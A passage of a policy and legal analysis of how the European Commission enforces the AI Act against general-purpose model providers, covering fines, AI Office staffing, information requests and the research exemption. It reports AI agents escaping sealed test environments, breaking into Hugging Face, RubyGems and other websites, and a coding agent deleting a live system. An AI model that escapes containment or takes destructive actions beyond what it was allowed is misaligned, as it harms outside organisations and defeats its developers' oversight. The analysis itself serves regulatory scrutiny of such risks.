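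The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk. Oddly, it doesn't require one before a recall, for which the only written condition is that it be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still want strong evidence before letting the Commission take a product off the market. So in most cases, somebody has to test the model before the Commission can force a company to make it safer.

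A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission may make them binding before it closes the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle the same way.

On 11 September, when asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His reported reply to Amodei on 14 September was milder.

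Under the July rules, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a first look suggests an infringement. If the company in Toronto told the AI Office about its model in February and the officials were alarmed by what they learned over the summer, they might be able to stop the September release. But Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a company could argue in court that the Commission had used procedural rules to give itself a power the legislators had not granted.

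#### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, supplies misleading information, ignores a required measure or refuses access to its model. The limit, on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

- For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, 3% is €1.2 billion. This is more than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €1.2 billion.
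- For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million. This is less than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, smaller companies can lose a larger share of their turnover.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every breach it lists. The legislators were right not to lower it for these refusals, because a company with a dangerous model might otherwise pay the smaller fine to keep evaluators out.

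A fine could be far below the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and its investigative steps restart that period, so a company may have retired the model long before it pays.

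### The people who do the checking

A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the safety team at 36. Virkkunen also told a member of the European Parliament in June that the safety team had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, 2026, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

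Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office and that they depended on the EU's budget for 2027. The office therefore could not count on them when Regnier spoke. McNeil was premature in writing at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office with these 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies.

If between 5 and 15 companies have systemic-risk duties, as the experts behind the code expected, a safety team of 38 has about three to eight people per company. That may be enough to read a Model Report closely and challenge a weak argument, but not to repeat a company's tests for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation each time it releases a model. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This is good advice,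 although a company just outside that group would get little scrutiny.

Five members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission in May that the office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the combined size of the two teams. The office also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

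The office has outside help from a Scientific Panel of 60 members, though the panel had only just held its first meeting when enforcement began. The office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had earlier reported that the post was still vacant well after applications closed. By October the Commission still faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

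### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information around 24 August, the date the lawyer Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Next Web dated them to 1 September, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them. According to The Next Web, Regnier said the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright.

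Each request was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company can't be fined for declining to answer a simple request, although it must not give misleading answers. The AI Act has no such exception, and a provider that ignores a request under Article 91 risks the full fine.

Writing to so many companies at once was a reasonable start. Christoph had suggested in May that the office send routine questions to everyone who had signed the code, rather than wait for something to go wrong. Officials can compare the answers and see which companies lack a convincing plan for a given risk, such as the theft of their models. But 34 compliance staff have to read all the answers, which still contain only what the companies report about themselves.

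The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic more directly. In October, Virkkunen told an AI summit in Dublin that the AI Office had asked them about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, linked the requests to the summer's hacking incidents. The office had apparently found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

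This is the best evidence so far that the Commission does not simply accept what it receives. It could also lead to an evaluation for compliance, which Article 92 allows when formal requests have not produced enough information. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, had wanted the Commission to do more than read submissions carefully. After the attack on Hugging Face, he complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

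### The wait for Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model "following our constructive engagement with Anthropic", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

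Anthropic had unveiled the first version of Mythos in April. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to ask that ENISA get access. Anthropic made an offer after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, but the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source told Agence Europe that the priority was now to agree on the terms (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Part of the delay was therefore on the European side, where the agency had to be able to protect a powerful hacking tool from theft before examining it.

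The American order of June accounts for less than three of the 15 weeks between the San Francisco meeting and Regnier's announcement, although Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that when Mythos 5 returned, it was at first available only to approved American organisations. The two sides also spent months arguing about the nature and scope of the access. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

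ENISA's tests seem to have taken place outside the system that the AI Act was designed to create, although The Next Web called them one of the first clear examples of it. Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and for defensive purposes only, and ENISA is not the AI Office. Nothing in Regnier's statement suggests that the Commission had used Article 92, which would have let it set a deadline and threaten a fine. The Commission may have thought that a friendly agreement would work better. The new powers may also have hurried the talks along, but the Commission has not said whether they did.

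ENISA also did not have the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, did not have it either, so Anthropic was not singling out the EU. Still, an agency that waits three months for a model will often be testing a version that is no longer the newest. The Commission hopes to shorten the wait with a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, and a common procedure for access.

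### Anthropic before the Parliament

Members of the European Parliament also had difficulty getting answers from Anthropic. In May, the company declined to meet them and ENISA to discuss the cyber risks of Mythos, citing short notice, IAPP reported. It appeared before the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection on 14 July. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, according to White in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

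Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, asked what Anthropic was doing to keep the model out of the wrong hands and prevent its use "for geopolitical gain". Greenberg described Project Glasswing, in which about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries were using Anthropic's technology to find holes in software. He said they had found more than 10,000 in the first month. His answer makes a good case for the model's usefulness, but it does little to reassure Europeans who fear that Washington might cut off access again. Van Sparrentak told Politico afterwards that the hearing showed Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

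Her conclusion goes too far. A technical employee may know more about a model's safeguards than a head of public policy does, and Anthropic was negotiating with ENISA at the time. But only a more senior representative could have made promises for the company. The Parliament cannot force a company to send the witness it wants, so the episode is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than of what would happen if the Commission made a formal demand.

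### Can Europe curb companies it depends on?

Sceptics doubt that the EU can control the AI industry. Euronews reported that after von der Leyen's speech, some members of the European Parliament pointed out that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe. The events of the summer seem to support them. The US government had Fable 5 taken offline three days after its public release, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), while the EU needed months to get a look at Mythos 5.

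The sceptics' case is strongest on the power to withdraw a model, because the developer knows that withdrawal would also hurt its European customers. A recall may hardly work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Next Web gives the example of Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Commission could order Moonshot to stop offering it in Europe, but could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

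The threat of American retaliation is another obstacle. In July, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The US could respond to a large fine on OpenAI with tariffs on European cars, and the commissioners who would have to approve the fine might decide that it isn't worth the risk.

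No large company wants to lose the European market. Suppose the company with a turnover of €40 billion makes €10 billion of that in the EU. The maximum fine of €1.2 billion is 12% of its annual European sales, so it would rather pay than leave. The Commission can therefore fine such a company without much fear that it will withdraw its models. Christoph points out that online platforms began to take the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission opened proceedings against several of them, even though it fined nobody in the first year.

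A fine of €1.2 billion is only about six weeks of the company's European sales. If the company expected to lose three months of sales by holding back a model for more tests, it might prefer to risk the fine. The Commission would then need to use its power to withdraw the model, which, unlike a fine, would also hurt Europe.

A company can also avoid choosing between obeying and leaving by selling its ordinary models in Europe and its most powerful one only elsewhere. It would lose little revenue. The reply's argument is right about whole companies but much weaker for single models. Withholding the most powerful model would protect Europeans from some of its dangers, but not from an attack by agents running in another country.

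The cooperation seen so far does not settle the argument, because Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit when ENISA uses their models to find weaknesses in European software. A real test would be a demand that costs a company money and that it would not otherwise have met, such as stronger safeguards on a profitable model. The Commission's supporters would have good evidence for their view if the company changed the model. The sceptics would have good evidence for theirs if the company withheld the model from Europe, or if the Commission dropped the demand after a complaint from Washington.

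If the AI Office could get full access to a model within a few weeks in its first compulsory evaluation, against the developer's wishes, the wait for access to Mythos 5 would seem to have happened because the Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. If its testers found a danger that the company's own report had missed, that would be better evidence of their ability than adding staff.

By early December the Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation or a fine under these rules, although Bloomberg reported that it was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that campaigners were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement. Touzet had said in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, a period that ends around the start of February 2027.

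## Whether the rules reach models still in the laboratory

A check on what OpenAI and Anthropic sell could have missed the break-ins they disclosed in July 2026, in which models they were testing got into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July. According to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, had left a sealed test environment. Soares reported that an agent running on both models compromised Hugging Face, and Bot Mutiny adds that the incident affected customers in the EU. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins ten days after OpenAI's disclosure.

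In October, Virkkunen also mentioned losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some of the agents had attacked European, Australian and American websites. The evaluators are an awkward case for the AI Act because it puts its duties on the provider of a model, and an outside tester whose own test environment fails is not the provider. Both Brussels and Amodei nevertheless want more outside testing.

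### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2 of the Act, which sets its scope, contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This would cover a university's model for studying how neural networks store facts, but not a company's next flagship model, because the company means to sell it.

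Article 2(8), which is broader and more relevant here, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it for first use in the EU or starts using it there itself. The company must still obey other EU laws during this work, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

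The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. On a literal reading, an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose model in law, so the duties for such models cannot apply to it.

The legislators had good reasons for this. A laboratory tries out many versions of a model and never releases most of them. Testers also have to provoke dangerous behaviour to find it, and a company that risked a fine for every alarming result might test less.

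Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption settles the matter. According to Bot Mutiny, he argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less certain. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, focused on when a product reaches the market, and that experts have no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

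Scannell also argued that the law never envisaged agents that escape during testing. In May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) had written in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the legislators did not have agents in mind. They gave the example of Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Amazon was already using Kiro, so the Act's product concepts fit that case, but they fit an agent that escapes from a test much less well.

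### The case for duties during development

The wording of Article 55 is the main argument against Scannell's reading. Its duty to assess and mitigate covers risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. A recital on serious incidents also mentions those caused by a model's development. If the rules covered nothing before release, the legislators would have had little reason to mention development in either place.

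Another recital in the Act covers loss of control, listing the risk that models might copy themselves or train other models. Scannell therefore goes too far if he means that nobody foresaw this kind of danger, but he is right that the Act has no specific rule for an agent that escapes from a test.

Both sides can quote Recital 97. It states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but the next sentence excludes models that a company uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so this one is unlikely to decide the dispute.

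The Commission has long taken the broader view. Its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models say that a model's life begins at the start of its main training run, and treat later versions built on that run as the same model. In September it told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The code of practice follows the same approach. Its tests begin during training, and its security rules cover theft or sabotage by the model itself.

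#### Two ways to reconcile the texts

On one reading, a company has no enforceable duties until it releases a model in the EU, but must then be able to show that it managed the risks during development. This fits the text quite well, because under the recitals the research exemption does not excuse a company from complying once the model reaches the market.

But suppose that the company in Toronto is testing its new model in July 2027 when the model escapes and disrupts a hospital in Lisbon. Horrified, the company cancels the release. Because it never placed the model on the market, it never had any duties for it. The law would therefore tend to fail for the models that frighten companies most, since those are the ones they are most likely to cancel.

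The other solution is to apply the duties from the start of training if the company intends to sell the model in Europe. Lawyers often prefer a specific rule to a general one when the two conflict, and Article 55 deals with a few very capable models, while Article 2(8) exempts all AI research. The exemption would still protect universities, developers of smaller models and companies working on new high-risk systems. But it would give the leading laboratories almost no protection, and a judge might hesitate to read so large an exception into Article 2(8) when the text doesn't contain it.

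### The remark of 17 April

Regnier made his broadest statement on this subject on 17 April, five months before he answered Amodei. Discussing Anthropic's cybersecurity models, he said the company's commitment to the code covered risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", Reuters reported.

The Commission's September reply said companies must show that their services are safe to be allowed to operate in the bloc. The April version required a company to examine a model's risks even if it kept the model out of Europe. That requirement makes more sense as protection, because criminals could use a hacking tool sold only in the United States to attack a port in Denmark.

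But its legal basis is weaker. Regnier derived the obligation from the voluntary code, while the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the EU market. A non-signatory such as Meta could reply that it never accepted any obligation for models it sells elsewhere.

The remark also concerns where a company sells a model, not whether it has finished testing it. A model that American customers already use has left the laboratory. But "may or may not" can also describe a model that the company has not yet decided whether to release. So the remark is decent evidence that the Commission never thought a company's responsibility began with a European launch, but only weak evidence that the Commission meant to supervise tests.

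### How the arguments fare on the incidents

Scannell assumes that the models were not yet on the EU market when they escaped. That may be wrong for one of them, because Faegre Drinker described only the more powerful of OpenAI's two models as unreleased. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe in July, it could not rely on an exemption for work done before release.

OpenAI might answer that it was testing a special version of Sol. But under the Commission's guidelines, a version built on the same training run is still the same model. Officials wouldn't necessarily have to work out which of the two models did what, either. A single agent ran on both, so when OpenAI failed to contain the agent, it failed to contain Sol. This argument is the Commission's best basis for a case, and it avoids most of the dispute about the exemption.

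The unreleased model is a harder case. Officials could point to the exception for real-world testing, since Hugging Face is a real company with real customers. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, with the aim of gathering data. OpenAI had put its models in a sealed environment to keep them away from the outside world, so their escape does not fit that definition. The exception would fit a test in which a company deliberately lets a model work on the open internet. Even then, losing the exemption would not in itself put the company in breach, and the Commission would have to find a duty that it had broken.

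An anonymous Commission official offered another theory in October. "We won't enforce in the testing phase", the official said, according to Bot Mutiny. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official thought had happened with Hugging Face, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The theory sensibly aims to leave ordinary research alone and respond when outsiders are harmed. But no article of the Act makes the law begin to apply when a model escapes. The comparison with a virus does not help much either. Biological safety rules set out how a laboratory must contain a virus before anything goes wrong, and a law that applied only from the moment of a leak could not require those precautions. The official's view works better as a policy on which cases to pursue, assuming the duties had applied all along.

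Timing is another difficulty, because Article 101, on fines, began to apply only on 2 August 2026, after both disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that was not subject to fines at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after that date, such as weak containment that a company had not fixed.

The answer therefore depends mainly on what the company has done, or plans to do, with the model:

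| The model's situation | Best ground for applying the Act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in the EU and under further test | The company already has duties for it | A claim that the test version is a different model |
| In testing before a planned EU release | Article 55 covers risks from development | Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose model |
| On sale only outside the EU | The code, if the company signed it | The model is not on the EU market |
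| For the company's own use only | Everyday use is no longer testing | The company may never place it on the EU market |

The bottom row is closest to Amodei's worry about AI that builds its successor. When a company uses a finished model to write code for the next one, it is developing the new model and using the old one as a tool. The exemption for testing should no longer cover the old model, and Article 2(6) may not cover it either if it also does commercial work. But a laboratory in San Francisco that uses a model only in its own offices has neither sold it in the EU nor put it into service there, so the Commission would need a court to interpret the rules broadly for them to apply.

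The Commission has a reasonable chance of applying the rules to laboratory models that it can connect to the European market. EU courts tend to read exemptions narrowly and to consider a law's purpose, and one purpose of the AI Act is to protect Europeans from harmful AI. The exemption and the Act's focus on the market would together probably prevent the Commission from applying the rules to a model that a company never intends to release.

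### From questions to investigations

The Commission began enforcement without waiting for an answer to the legal question. In early September, Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent its first requests to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents became public on 14 October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies.

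Some of the Commission's questions concern work in the laboratory. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests had asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission would have little reason to ask this if it thought testing was outside its remit. But the companies can answer without conceding that the Act applies, so their replies do not settle whether it does.

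On the same day, the European Commission held a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on loss of control, recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor models. The experts warned that leading laboratories were building more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices. They also feared that companies might not be reporting many of the incidents, Bot Mutiny wrote. Virkkunen still maintained that day that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

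She did not strictly contradict the experts, because good rules can exist alongside bad practices. But their fear about unreported incidents is serious for the Commission, which learns of most incidents from the companies. One such case had already occurred in May, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that hosts software for programmers. According to Soares, the Commission admitted that OpenAI had not filed the report that the Act required. If the Act did require one, its duty to report incidents covers at least some tests. That is hard to reconcile with Scannell's view and with the official's assurance that the Commission would not enforce in the testing phase.

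On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment, and neither had announced whether it would rely on the exemption.

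Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is a better theory than the virus comparison because Article 55 requires risk assessment. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. It may need such evidence to show that the incidents concern the European market, and not only American companies.

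Opening an investigation would not decide whether the exemption applies. OpenAI and Anthropic could claim it in their replies to the Commission's preliminary findings, and again in court. When replying, they would have access to the Commission's file under the rules that Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises. A final judgment would probably take years, and the companies would release many more models in that time.

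#### Other laws on testing

American authorities have an easier starting point. According to Bot Mutiny, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from both companies on 14 October. A non-profit has also sued OpenAI under California's law against computer crime, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Such a law applies whether or not the model that broke into a computer is on the market, although a court may still have to decide what it means for a company to intend something its model did by itself.

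European victims could also look to liability law. Gori pointed out to Soares that under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. This would be a very strong defence for a company whose agent escaped from a sealed test. Gori questioned whether a developer's good intentions should be enough, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent the escape. Examining what the developer did is fairer to the victims, who had no say in how the company ran its test. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reported renewed calls for a European law on AI liability and listed harm during testing among the disputed questions.

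### What depends on the exemption

If the exemption covers everything before release, the Commission can check the models companies sell but has no authority over what those models do in the months before. A company could keep its best model in-house for a year and use it to build the next one without any obligation to the Commission. Even a perfect test at release would come too late for Hugging Face. Proof of safety at release therefore cannot address the danger Amodei describes. Strict release rules might even make matters slightly worse by giving companies a reason to keep powerful models in-house for longer.

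If the exemption does not apply, Regnier's answer covers much more than the word "services" suggests. Companies would have to contain their models and assess the risks during training and testing, and report escapes. The Commission could also intervene before a launch. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they could require, and suggested restricting a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the safety problems. Such a restriction would be more useful than a recall, which has no effect on a model that is not on sale. It would also slow some development, which would bring the Commission closer to Amodei's position than Regnier's remarks implied.

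Under the official's theory, which lies between the two, the Commission would act only after an escape. That is reasonable for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which did little damage and served as a warning. It would work much less well against the botnet Amodei fears, because the first escape might do the damage.
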